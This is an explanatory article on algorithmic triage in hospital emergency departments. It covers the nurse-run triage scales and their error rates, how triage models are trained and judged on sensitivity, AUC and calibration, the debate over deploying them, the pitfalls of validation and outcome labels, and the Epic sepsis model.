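# Algorithmic triage in hospitals: safety, reliability and accountability

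## How hospitals rank patients by urgency, and what the software adds

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because they seldom have a free doctor and bed for everyone who comes in, and treating patients in order of arrival would leave some of the sickest waiting behind others who could safely wait all day. The principle took shape on French battlefields in the early nineteenth century, and civilian hospitals adopted it in the twentieth. Today a nurse usually assigns each patient an acuity level, or urgency category, within minutes of arrival and with the help of a written scale. Most scales run from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

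Algorithmic triage uses software for part of this work. Some programs estimate a patient's risk from vital signs and past records and show the estimate to the nurse. With others, patients answer questions at home before they set out for hospital. The software is appealing because a nurse has only a few minutes and a handful of measurements, and a computer can search years of records in a second. It is harder to say whether the tools make patients safer, and who is responsible when one ranks a patient wrongly.

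### From the front door to an acuity level

About 94% of emergency departments in the United States use a triage scale called the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised it in 1998. The nurse works through four decision points, A to D, in a fixed order. Suppose a 67-year-old woman walks in with a fever and a four-day cough.

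At point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, emergency drugs or a blood transfusion. If she does, she is level 1 and the sorting stops. This patient is talking and breathing unaided, so the nurse goes on to point B and asks whether she is likely to deteriorate, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. If any of these is true, she is level 2. Point B depends heavily on judgement, and research that the Emergency Nurses Association cites found that nurses' accuracy at this step was only about 43%. The nurse finds the woman tired but alert, and moves on.

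At point C, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the visit will use. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. Several blood tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions do not count. The woman will probably need blood tests and an X-ray, which puts her at level 3.

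At point D, the nurse checks that answer against the patient's vital signs. For an adult, the nurse must reconsider if the pulse is above 100, the breathing rate is above 20 a minute or the blood oxygen saturation is below 92%. The woman's pulse is 96, but she is taking 24 breaths a minute, so the nurse reconsiders and may raise her to level 2. If she takes a drug that slows the heart, her pulse is less reassuring than it looks. The handbook advises nurses to consider older patients' vital signs in the context of their medicines, which requires someone at the desk to know what those medicines are.

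The triage level should describe the patient, not how busy the department is. The Emergency Nurses Association says it is not uncommon for colleagues to press a triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full, and calls this dangerous. The index sets no maximum wait for any level.

The Manchester Triage System, common in Britain and much of Europe, sets a maximum wait for each level of urgency. Zaloznik Djordjevic, Fekonja and Strnad (2026) describe how it works in *Manchester Triage System*. The nurse picks whichever of 53 flowcharts fits the complaint, for example "shortness of breath in adults", and then looks for "discriminators", signs such as low oxygen saturation or severe pain. These determine which of five colours the patient is given: red, orange, yellow, green or blue. The maximum waits are 0, 10, 60, 120 and 240 minutes respectively, according to *Which low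 urgent triaged febrile children are suitable for a fast track?*, a European study of children with fever. Any high-risk sign puts the patient in a more urgent category by default. Nurses may override the result, but they must justify and record the change.

Very few patients are placed in the most urgent category. *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System* (Gräff, Berger and colleagues, 2026) covers 355,135 emergency patients at University Hospital Bonn between 2014 and 2023. In every year, just over 1% were red and about half were green.

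### How often nurses misrank patients, and what it costs

Undertriage is the error of assigning a patient a less urgent level than their condition requires, and overtriage is the error of assigning a more urgent one. Nobody can observe a patient's true urgency on arrival, so researchers usually judge the assigned level afterwards by what the patient turned out to need.

The largest such count comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. A panel of emergency physicians and nurses wrote rules for identifying triage errors. For example, a level 3 patient who later needed a critical intervention was undertriaged, and a level 2 patient who used fewer than two types of resource was overtriaged. The researchers applied these rules to 5.3 million adult visits at 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Nurses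 had mistriaged 32.2% of the visits, with 28.9% rated too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough.

That 3.3% is low only because most visits are not critical. Nurses had assigned level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of the patients who needed a critical intervention. The rest included stroke patients at level 4 who needed clot-dissolving drugs. Undertriage rates also differed threefold between departments, so the same scale protects patients better in some departments than in others.

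The rules behind these figures cannot fully separate patients whom the nurse misjudged from those who got worse after triage. The visits also date from 2016 to 2020, before the current fifth version of the index. Other measurements are more favourable. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) pooled earlier studies and found that the index identified 81.5% of patients who went on to intensive care. Errors are far more common in some groups. Of children who came to 15 American emergency departments with behavioural health symptoms, nurses overtriaged 57.1% and undertriaged 8.5%, according to HealthDay's *Over, Undertriage in ED Common for Children With Behavioral Health Symptoms* (2026).

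Undertriage harms patients by placing them in the queue behind people who need care less. How much time they lose depends on the illness. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, compared undertriaged with correctly triaged patients in three emergencies. Undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 33 minutes longer for an order for blood-pressure drugs. Those with a tear in the wall of the aorta waited 9 minutes longer for an order for the scan that reveals it, and left the department for definitive care 64 minutes later. Earlier studies put the death rate from some of these tears at 0.5% to 2% for each hour after symptoms begin. Undertriage made almost no difference for patients with major heart attacks, probably because nurses in these hospitals follow a protocol for recording a rapid electrocardiogram,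 which took a median of under five minutes at every acuity level.

Much of the harm from overtriage falls on sicker patients, who need the beds and attention it uses up. It also causes crowding, which is itself dangerous. Wandl and colleagues cite a study in which patients admitted during overcrowded periods had a 34% higher risk of dying within ten days than those admitted at quieter times. Overtriaged patients lose out too, because minor cases that might have gone through a fast-track area end up in the main department.

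On average, patients lose little time to triage errors. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that undertriaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than comparable patients who were triaged correctly. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer and spent an extra 42 minutes in the department. Software that removed all these errors would therefore save most patients little time, and would have to be justified largely by its benefit to the few for whom half an hour matters.

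### Three kinds of software

A **triage model** is a statistical model, trained on past visits, that estimates a patient's risk or acuity level. It uses what the nurse has just recorded (age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure, temperature, breathing rate) and, in many models, items from the health record, the electronic file of a patient's diagnoses, drugs, tests and visits. Those items may be blank for a patient who is new to the hospital. The nurse sees a suggested level or a probability, such as a 6% risk of intensive care, and then decides which level to assign.

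Such a model can add most by drawing on the health record. In the 2023 study, Sax and colleagues found that patients on insulin or a common class of diabetes tablets had a 30% higher risk of undertriage than otherwise similar patients, and that a recent stay in intensive care raised the risk by more than a third. The record shows both the medication and the stay, but a nurse with a queue may not have time to look for them. For the woman with the cough, a model could display her heart drug before anyone thought to ask about it.

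An **online triage tool** advises patients where and how soon to seek care, usually before they arrive. The advice is based on the patient's own answers to a set of questions, generally without a nurse's measurements or anyone seeing the patient. The tool may recommend self-care, a routine appointment, an urgent visit to a doctor, or a trip to an emergency department. The patient is often the only person who acts on the recommendation, though in some services a clinician checks it. Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, report that patients in England sent about 2.7 million online consultation requests to general practices in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. Not all of the systems that handle these requests use AI, but they are how online triage reaches patients.

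A **language model**, such as the kind behind chatbots, is an AI system trained on text to read and write ordinary prose. It can suggest an acuity level for the nurse to consider, based on the nurse's notes or a transcript of the conversation at the desk. It can also advise patients who describe their symptoms in their own words, without a fixed questionnaire.

The triage conversation can contain much of the information needed to judge urgency. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues*, published in October 2026, researchers gave a language model 400 cases that belonged at level 1 or 2. The model ranked 68.5% of them too low when it had only structured data, and 5.5% when it also had a dialogue. However, the dialogues were synthetic, and real patients may not mention the key symptom as readily.

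Results also differ a good deal between language models. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (2026) compared nurses' and two models' rankings of 1,505 children with a physician's. Nurses were wrong by two or more levels in 1.8% of cases, ChatGPT 4o in 0.7% and Grok 3 in 5.0%. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Training a triage model on past visits

Developers start with a large file of past visits, with one row per visit. *From Conventional to Intelligent Triage* (Bala, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight such projects, with files ranging from about 2,000 visits to more than 2.6 million. The developers keep only the columns that a nurse would have had at triage, because a laboratory result that arrived two hours later would reveal what the software is supposed to predict.

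Developers attach an outcome label to each row of training data, recording the event that the model is to predict. Admission to intensive care is a common choice. The label is an imperfect proxy for urgency, since admission can depend on whether a bed was free. Models that are all called "triage models" can also predict quite different events. Among the projects that Bala and colleagues reviewed, one predicted admission to hospital, another a stay of under four hours, and a third whether the patient would need an electrocardiogram within two hours, so these models would rank the same patients differently.

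Developers then fit the program to the past visits. It predicts the label for each visit, compares the prediction with the actual label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the total error, repeating the process many times. XGBoost, the method that most consistently did best in the review, builds a long series of small decision trees. An early tree might split patients by breathing rate and then by age, and XGBoost builds each later tree to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Some developers also convert the nurse's typed notes into numbers and add them as extra columns.

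Finally, the developers test the model on visits they held back from training, because a model can memorise quirks of its training data that don't apply to other patients. One Taiwanese team in the review trained a neural network on data from 282,971 visits to predict hospital admission. At the chosen setting, it flagged 67% of the patients whom doctors later admitted and did not flag 78% of those they sent home.

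### What the accuracy figures mean

A tool's sensitivity is the share of urgent patients whom it flags. Its specificity is the share of non-urgent patients whom it leaves unflagged. Both depend on a threshold, the predicted risk above which the tool flags a patient.

The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a method scores a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, pooled four studies of models that predict critical illness in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. Conventional triage scored between 0.74 and 0.80 in the same studies.

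Calibration is how closely predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 5% risk, about five of them should have the outcome. Doubling every patient's predicted risk would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order, but the predictions would mislead anyone who acted on them.

Nurse triage has a similar fault. *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index* (Nguyen, 2026) covers 418,025 stays at one American hospital. Patients aged 80 and over died or entered intensive care about twice as often as would be expected of adults under 65 with the same acuity levels. A level 3 should therefore not be taken to mean the same risk in both age groups.

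If 200 of a department's 10,000 visits involve a patient who needs critical care, a tool with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag 160 of those patients and miss 40. It would also wrongly flag 20% of the other 9,800 patients, or 1,960. Only 160 of the 2,120 flagged patients, about 7.5%, would need critical care.

Because critical illness is rare, a tool that is 80% accurate can still be wrong in more than nine out of ten of its alarms. The same problem affects triage by nurses. In the Kaiser Permanente data, nurses' specificity for critical needs was 83.4%, but only 3.3% of the patients they placed at level 1 or 2 went on to need a critical intervention. A flag can still be useful, because in the example it raises a patient's chance of being critical from 2% to 7.5%, while an unflagged patient's chance falls to about 0.5%.

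Moving the threshold raises one measure and lowers the other. Suppose the scores of critical and non-critical patients each follow a bell curve of the same width. A tool that reaches 80% on both measures then has an AUC of about 0.88, close to the pooled figure above, and its performance at other thresholds can be calculated.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Critical patients found | Critical patients missed | False alarms | Critical share of flagged patients |
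|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90% | 66% | 180 | 20 | 3,332 | 5.1% |
| Middle | 80% | 80% | 160 | 40 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| Higher | 60% | 92% | 120 | 80 | 784 | 13.3% |

Going from the middle threshold to the lower one finds 20 more critical patients but adds 1,372 false alarms, or about 69 for each extra patient found. That is worthwhile only if missing a critical patient is at least 69 times as bad as a false alarm. How bad a false alarm is depends on what staff do when a patient is flagged. A second look from a nurse takes little time, but using a resuscitation bed unnecessarily may seriously harm another patient who needs it.

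The same tradeoff between undertriage and overtriage appears in real records. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, published in July 2026, reports how a Swedish model for ambulance crews performed on Norwegian trauma data. Crews had undertriaged 56% of the severely injured and overtriaged 30.6% of the others. One setting of the model would have cut undertriage to 5% but raised overtriage to 61%. Another would have cut undertriage to 16.8% and raised overtriage to 35%.

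A hospital that wants to make this choice for itself needs sensitivity and specificity at a stated threshold. Ashour and colleagues could not get both figures for most of the studies they reviewed, so they pooled AUCs instead. From the few studies with enough detail, they projected that software might prevent 12 to 38 missed critical cases per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false alarms. Those numbers rest on assumed rates of critical illness and have not been observed in any emergency department.

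## Four views on using algorithms for triage

Clinicians and researchers who accept these figures still disagree about what hospitals should do. Some want triage nurses to use models now, and others want trials first. A third group wants software to assess patients before they leave home, and a fourth wants clinicians to keep ranking patients themselves. Some people hold parts of more than one view.

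### Use triage models now to support nurses

The case for acting now comes largely from people who built or tested one triage model, TriageGO. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins University, and Scott Levin, who helped develop the tool there, made this case in ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for American emergency physicians. They first object that triage is inconsistent, because the Emergency Severity Index relies heavily on the nurse's intuition and uses vital signs as its only objective data. They also object that the index separates patients poorly, because 50% to 70% of them end up at level 3, where waits are long and the course of the illness is uncertain.

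Hinson and Levin think better training would not solve this. Even if nurses in the Kaiser Permanente departments had applied the index perfectly, they would have assigned 59.7% of patients to level 3. Hinson and Levin give the example of two patients with chest pain and similar vital signs. One is a healthy 20-year-old, and the other is 70 and has high blood pressure, high cholesterol and diabetes. Both would be level 3 and wait in the same queue, although the older patient is at far greater risk. A nurse could raise the older patient to level 2 at point B, but nurses often get that step wrong.

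TriageGO ranks patients by risk, as Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. The model estimates three probabilities: that the patient will die in hospital or need intensive care, that they will need emergency surgery, and that doctors will admit them. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, the tool suggests triage level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears within seconds, with an explanation in plain language.

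Supporters also point to crowding. American emergency departments receive more than 145 million visits a year, and Levin and colleagues argue that demand far beyond supply harms patients and burns out staff. They hope to relieve much of this pressure by moving patients to less urgent triage levels. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* (2022), Levin says the software helps nurses confidently identify more low-risk patients, who can then take a quicker route through the department. Ken Shanahan, a nurse who directs emergency medicine at UMass Memorial Medical Center, told TechTarget that his department adopted a rival model, KATE, because admitted patients were stuck there waiting for beds upstairs and other people were leaving before anyone saw them. Triage software can't create those beds, but it may help staff decide who can safely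 wait.

Supporters also expect fairer triage. Hinson and Levin accept that a model can learn bias from its training data, but they attribute most of it to the people and institutions that produced the data. They argue that the same statistical methods can expose this bias and help correct it while the nurse is still deciding.

These advocates have money at stake. Johns Hopkins, Hinson and Levin are entitled to royalties from TriageGO. The Danaher Corporation, whose subsidiary sells the tool, employs both men and paid for the 2026 study. Andrew Taylor, an emergency physician at the University of Virginia and the study's last author, has research funding from another Danaher subsidiary.

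The study measures the financial effects of TriageGO at three emergency departments in the Yale New Haven system. After they adopted the tool, visits rose by 9.6% and revenue by $15.4 million. Of that revenue, $12.6 million was extra margin if most of a department's costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million was if each visit costs the same as before. The researchers credit the tool with shortening the typical stay by about 5%, which would make room for roughly 5% more patients, so something else probably explains part of the rise in visits.

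Taylor wants hospitals to judge the tools primarily on patient care rather than cost. UVA Health's *Doctors Develop Guiding Principles for Future of AI in Healthcare* describes a framework for doing this that he and Arwen Declan of Clemson University have proposed. They warn that cost-focused assessments overlook bias, opacity, lost jobs and damage to the relationship between patient and clinician. Taylor expects scrutiny of these problems to speed up good adoption, because it builds trust.

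### Wait for trials that measure what happens to patients

Two systematic reviews from 2026 reach a more cautious conclusion. One, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), examined 14 studies, all of which tested software on past records. Only five tested a model on data from separate hospitals or later patients, and only three reported calibration. The reviewers want randomised trials measuring outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals consider using the software.

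They reason that a prediction helps a patient only if it changes what staff do. A good model may make no difference if nurses tire of its alerts or if it interrupts their work at the wrong moment. Accuracy figures can also make a model look better than it is. One model in the review had an AUC of 0.93 for predicting admission to a neurological intensive care unit, yet at its chosen setting it found only 58% of the patients who went there. Mohamed and colleagues recommend ordinary randomised trials or stepped-wedge trials, in which every department eventually gets the tool, in a random order. A stepped-wedge trial would let a health system introduce a model everywhere and still learn whether it works.

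Ashour and colleagues would also require hospitals to test a model prospectively at several sites, and to check its calibration and fairness across patient groups, before using it routinely. Their review included a study of a triage model in live use at several hospitals. They judged the study to be at serious risk of bias because it compared patients before and after the model was introduced, with no control group, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

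Some researchers who get striking results from language models hold this view too. In April 2026 Peter Brodeur, Adam Rodman and colleagues published a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1-preview matched or outperformed two physicians at diagnosing 76 emergency patients from their records. Brodeur, a clinical fellow at a Boston hospital, told Fortune (2026) that the model also tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which could do more harm than good. Rodman, an internist at the same hospital, told Narang (*Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, 2026) that accurate diagnosis does not mean deploying a model will improve care. The model works from what a clinician has already gathered and cannot examine patients or hear the hesitation in their voices.

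In Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*, Rodman names emergency triage as one of the technology's two most promising uses. He imagines a system that runs over the health record in the background and looks for diagnostic errors before they happen. He opposes companies that would use such results to cut doctors out or reduce their supervision.

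Waiting for trial evidence also has drawbacks. While a trial runs, patients elsewhere depend on nurse triage, which has known errors, and nobody has to show each year that it still works. Language models also change faster than researchers can publish trial results. OpenAI had replaced o1-preview well before the *Science* study appeared, so a hospital that insisted on trial evidence for the exact model it planned to use might never start.

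### Assess patients online before they arrive

Online triage tools are meant to help at an earlier stage, when someone with a pain or a fever must decide whether to wait, call a doctor or go to hospital. Most people make that choice without medical training. Someone who stays at home with a heart attack delays treatment, while someone who goes to hospital with a minor complaint lengthens the queue. Software can ask any number of people the same standard questions at any hour.

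Supporters of algorithmic triage most often cite demand for care. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, which compares Infermedica's software with two nurse-run scales, attributes the surge in emergency visits to a growing and ageing population and easier access to care. General practices in England also need a way to rank patients' online requests. Sumant Ranji, who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, says in UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that the newest apps are meant to make care more accessible by advising patients directly. He says their makers do not intend them to replace clinicians.

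Patients also consult chatbots whether or not a health service offers them anything better. *ChatGPT for Medical Use Is a Cry for Help*, an opinion article in MedCity News, argues that these patients are trying to find a doctor rather than replace one. If so, the realistic alternative to a purpose-built online triage tool is often a general chatbot that no clinician supervises. SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* cites a February 2026 study in which ChatGPT often underestimated how serious a patient's condition was. Supporters of algorithmic triage can take this finding as a reason to build better tools, while critics can take it as a reason to distrust the whole approach.

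Ashour and colleagues found some support for assessing patients remotely. Services that did so by telephone or video reported that patients reached a clinical assessment 15% to 40% sooner. But many of these services put a clinician on the line, so the figures are weak evidence about software that patients use alone. The reviewers would keep such software as an aid under clinicians' oversight.

Developers such as Infermedica earn money when health services and insurers adopt their products. A health service with a fixed budget also saves money when fewer people come to hospital. Both developers and buyers may therefore be tempted to count every patient who stays at home as a success, even if nobody checks what happened to them afterwards. An American hospital that buys a model like TriageGO has the opposite incentive, because it earns more by treating more people.

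### Leave the ranking to clinicians

Experienced staff notice more at the triage desk than they type. Nine clinicians in England's National Health Service (NHS) described this in 2022 interviews for *Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in Emergency Triage*. The researchers asked them about DAISY, a triage robot that the NHS and the University of York were developing. A patient would enter their symptoms and use connected devices to measure their own pulse, blood pressure and temperature. Rules written by a medical expert would match this information to possible conditions and a level of urgency, and a clinician would then approve, amend or reject the resulting report.

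Several of the nine interviewees doubted that the robot, DAISY, would notice what they notice. One described patients whose measurements were all normal and said, "I just do not like the look of that patient." Others mentioned grey skin, body language and unusual quietness. A clinician might still worry about a patient who says they feel fine, but one interviewee feared that DAISY would accept the answer if the patient's measurements were normal.

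Even so, most of them favoured DAISY, provided that it worked alongside a clinician. They expected it to save time on routine questions, and one thought that patients might tell a robot about domestic abuse more readily than they would tell a person. The views of nine people on an unfinished machine don't establish how often a gut feeling is right. Nurses in the Kaiser Permanente departments had all these cues and still ranked many critically ill patients too low.

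In his September 2026 essay *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, the physician and columnist Sanjay Basu raises a related worry about patients who don't describe their illness in the expected words. He cites Dominique-Jean Larrey, the French army surgeon who treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction." Basu fears that software is reintroducing rank by treating a patient's social identity, or her fluency in describing symptoms, as a sign of how much care she needs. A woman who says only that she feels "just off" gives a program little information. One clinician interviewed about DAISY said that patients often tell staff they don't feel right, and that staff have to observe them closely to work out what they mean.

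Basu partly supports this view, because he does not object to software as such. He writes that any service with limited capacity must sort its patients, and that sorting is legitimate only to the extent that it follows need. Much of his evidence also counts against human triage. In the Kaiser Permanente data, for example, staff undertriaged Black patients about 19% more often than White patients. His argument supports leaving the decision to either the nurse or the software, whichever detects a need that the other misses.

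Professional organisations mostly defend clinicians' authority without rejecting the tools. The Emergency Nurses Association (2025), in a draft position statement, says triage is best done by clinicians with at least a registered nurse's education and specific training in triage, who use experience to identify important cues. The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* supports AI that will "support, rather than supplant human wisdom and nursing clinical judgment." A group of emergency medicine organisations takes a similar position in ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026), but reserves authority over patient care for physicians and says they should lead AI governance. Nurses make most triage decisions, so the two professions could agree that a human should be in charge but disagree about whether that should be a nurse or a physician.

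Test results support this view less than they once did. *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (EUSEM, 2025) reports a study in Vilnius that gave written cases to 44 nurses, six doctors and ChatGPT 3.5. The nurses ranked 65.5% of cases correctly and the software 50.4%. That model was already old, and a later one made fewer serious errors than nurses when triaging children. The argument about unseen cues doesn't depend on such scores, because written cases don't show anyone the patient's appearance.

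Nurses also disagree with one another. Sophia Henry, who has spent more than two decades in emergency departments, calls herself a sceptic about new technology, but in *AI is transforming healthcare* she argues for using AI in frontline care and for involving nurses in shaping it.

### What divides them

One dispute is about what accuracy on past cases proves. Rodman regards the *Science* result as evidence that a language model's skill at diagnosis extends from textbook cases to real records. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, by youcanknowthings, objects that the two physicians in the comparison were not emergency doctors and that the task was not really what emergency doctors do. Similarly, a triage model can predict admissions well without showing a nurse anything she would have missed.

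The two sides interpret evidence from live use differently. Hinson and Levin say that critically ill patients waited less after Johns Hopkins replaced the Emergency Severity Index with their tool in 2017. Reviewers who want trials ask how much of any such change is due to the software, and whether patients recover better as a result.

An average improvement may also hide harm to some patients, such as those with no local health record or those who struggle to describe their symptoms. How often this happens is a factual question, but it is a moral question whether a hospital may adopt a tool that helps most patients while ranking one group less accurately, and how many false alarms it should accept to find one more critical patient.

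Nearly everyone relies on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, but nobody can assume that the clinician will. Fortune describes a study in which 67% of physicians who had first advised against treatment changed their minds after an AI recommended it. They may have shown good judgement or undue deference, depending on whether the AI was right.

Hinson explained in Relias Media's *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that most hospitals using TriageGO also let nurses move only one level from its suggestion, although Levin and colleagues say that nurses keep the decision. If the tool suggests level 4 for a patient who belongs at level 2, a nurse bound by the one-level limit can raise the patient only to level 3.

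The patient in that example might reasonably blame the nurse, the hospital that set the limit or the company that sold the model. Rodman has pointed out that no formal framework exists for accountability when an AI makes a diagnosis. Hospitals that decline to use a model also face questions of accountability if a patient the software would have flagged comes to harm in the waiting room.

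## Does accuracy on past records show that a tool is safe?

Nearly all accuracy figures for triage models come from the records of past patients. Testing on these records puts nobody at risk and quickly rules out bad models. But a model can do well on them and still be unsafe, because future patients may differ from past ones and the records may be wrong about who was urgent.

### The stages of validation

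Developers usually start by testing a tool on held-out patients, whose visits they set aside before training. This is meant to catch overfitting, in which a model memorises its training cases instead of finding patterns that apply to new ones. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, Azzouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a severe case involving three models built from recorded conversations between nurses and patients at a hospital in Lille, France. The best model ranked all 526 training visits correctly but only about half of the 131 held-out visits. The paper's main result is 90% agreement with senior doctors. Combining the training and held-out visits also gives 90%, so the main result probably includes visits that the model had already seen.

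Held-out patients also become a less reliable test if developers use them repeatedly, because each adjustment fits the model a little more closely to those patients. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that predict which emergency patients at a Chinese hospital will become critically ill within 72 hours. The researchers had already examined their held-out group in an earlier analysis, so they did not treat it as independent and used cross-validation on the other 1,289 patients. They divided these patients into five parts, trained a model on four and tested it on the fifth. They rotated until every part had served as the test, and repeated the whole process ten times. XGBoost averaged an AUC of 0.831, and logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, averaged 0.821.

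Developers learn nothing about patients missing from their dataset, however they divide it. Wu and colleagues began with 61,384 adult visits that had an electronic triage record but studied only 1,842 patients. Most of the others had not gone on to observation or hospital care, which a nurse cannot know at triage. In Lille, only 657 of 73,236 visits had complete recordings and data, and fewer than ten volunteer nurses made the recordings. Only four of the 657 patients were at the most urgent level, far too few to show how often a model would miss someone in immediate danger.

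A test on later patients from the same hospital can show whether a model stays accurate as practice, record-keeping and the mix of illnesses change. A random split hides these changes because it puts old and new visits in both the training and test sets. Wu and colleagues say that their model still needs this test, although their records span four years. The review by Bala and colleagues includes a Taiwanese model that predicts who needs an electrocardiogram. It stayed accurate in both COVID-19 and other patient groups, with AUCs between 0.845 and 0.891. That result is reassuring about one kind of change, but it does not show that the model would work at another hospital.

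To find out whether a model works at other hospitals, researchers need external validation, which tests it on patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. The model may have learned patterns that reflect one hospital's practices, such as a readiness to send certain patients to intensive care, which may not hold elsewhere. External validation can show that a model does not transfer, but a good result applies only to the hospitals tested, since the next hospital may differ from them.

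In silent running, a hospital connects the model to its live records but hides the scores from staff. The model has to use whatever is in the record at that moment, including blanks, typing errors and vital signs that staff will later correct. The hospital can also count how many alerts its nurses would receive in a day. Because nobody reacts to the scores, they cannot alter the outcomes researchers use to judge the model. For the same reason, only live use can show whether nurses would believe a warning and whether acting on it would help the patient.

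### How outcome labels mislead

All these tests compare predictions with an outcome label, and no label records urgency directly. Some researchers use the level that the triage nurse assigned. A model trained on those levels learns to repeat the nurses' errors, and a test against them marks the model wrong whenever it corrects one. A model that copied the Kaiser Permanente nurses exactly would score 100% against their levels but would still underestimate the urgency of about a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention.

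Lansiaux and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking three senior emergency doctors to label each visit. The doctors saw the transcript, the vital signs and basic details such as age, but not the nurse's level or anything that happened later, so their labels do not depend on how staff then treated the patient. The labels are still opinions. The doctors initially disagreed on 155 of the 657 visits (23.6%) and settled these by discussion and majority vote. On those visits, a model's output could differ from the final label and still match one doctor's initial label.

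Other researchers judge accuracy against events, such as admission to hospital or intensive care. Admission depends on free beds and local habit as well as illness, so these events are less objective than they seem. A doctor may admit a frail patient who lives alone and send home a younger one with the same infection. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by defining a critical event broadly. They included patients who never got an intensive care bed if staff had put them on a ventilator or, during emergency resuscitation, started an infusion to raise their blood pressure. They did not count requests for an intensive care bed. Two emergency doctors checked the events without seeing the model's predictions.

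A harder problem is that prompt treatment can prevent the event that would have marked a patient as urgent. Suppose 100 patients arrive with asthma attacks that need immediate treatment. Eighty are wheezing loudly, so nurses take them straight through, and treatment keeps 60 of them out of intensive care. The other 20 are quiet because they are moving too little air to wheeze. Nurses leave them waiting, and 15 end up in intensive care.

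The record now shows the critical outcome in 20 of the 80 patients who wheezed loudly (25%) and 15 of the 20 quiet ones (75%). A model trained on this record would learn that loud wheezing means lower risk. It would usefully pick out the quiet patients whom the nurses had overlooked. But if nurses then trusted its low scores and let the wheezing patients wait, many of the 60 who had done well would deteriorate. Testing the model on this record has the same flaw, because researchers would count 65 false alarms against a model that correctly flagged all 100 patients as needing urgent care.

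More records of the same kind would not help, because the same nurses' decisions shape all of them. A partial remedy is to count urgent treatments as outcomes alongside the harms they prevent. Under Wu and colleagues' definition, a patient whom staff resuscitate with high-flow oxygen for acute respiratory failure counts as critical even if they never reach intensive care. But the label then depends on which treatments staff chose to give, so it brings back some of the influence of staff habits that the researchers were trying to remove.

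### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known failure of external validation in this field involves a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American health record software company, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a much lower pooled AUC of 0.65 from outside studies covering 922,754 patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that individual results ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

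The practical results were worse than you would expect from the AUC. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a study in two Texas emergency departments, cites earlier research on admitted patients in which the model, at the standard alert settings, found only 33% of the patients with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, only 12% had the condition.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. The model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, but a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model partly relied on a decision it was supposed to prompt. The outcome labels did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis. The model also transferred poorly between hospitals.

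Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and was higher than the first version's at every site. This time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's own, which ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. Public criticism of the first version appears to have led to the improvement.

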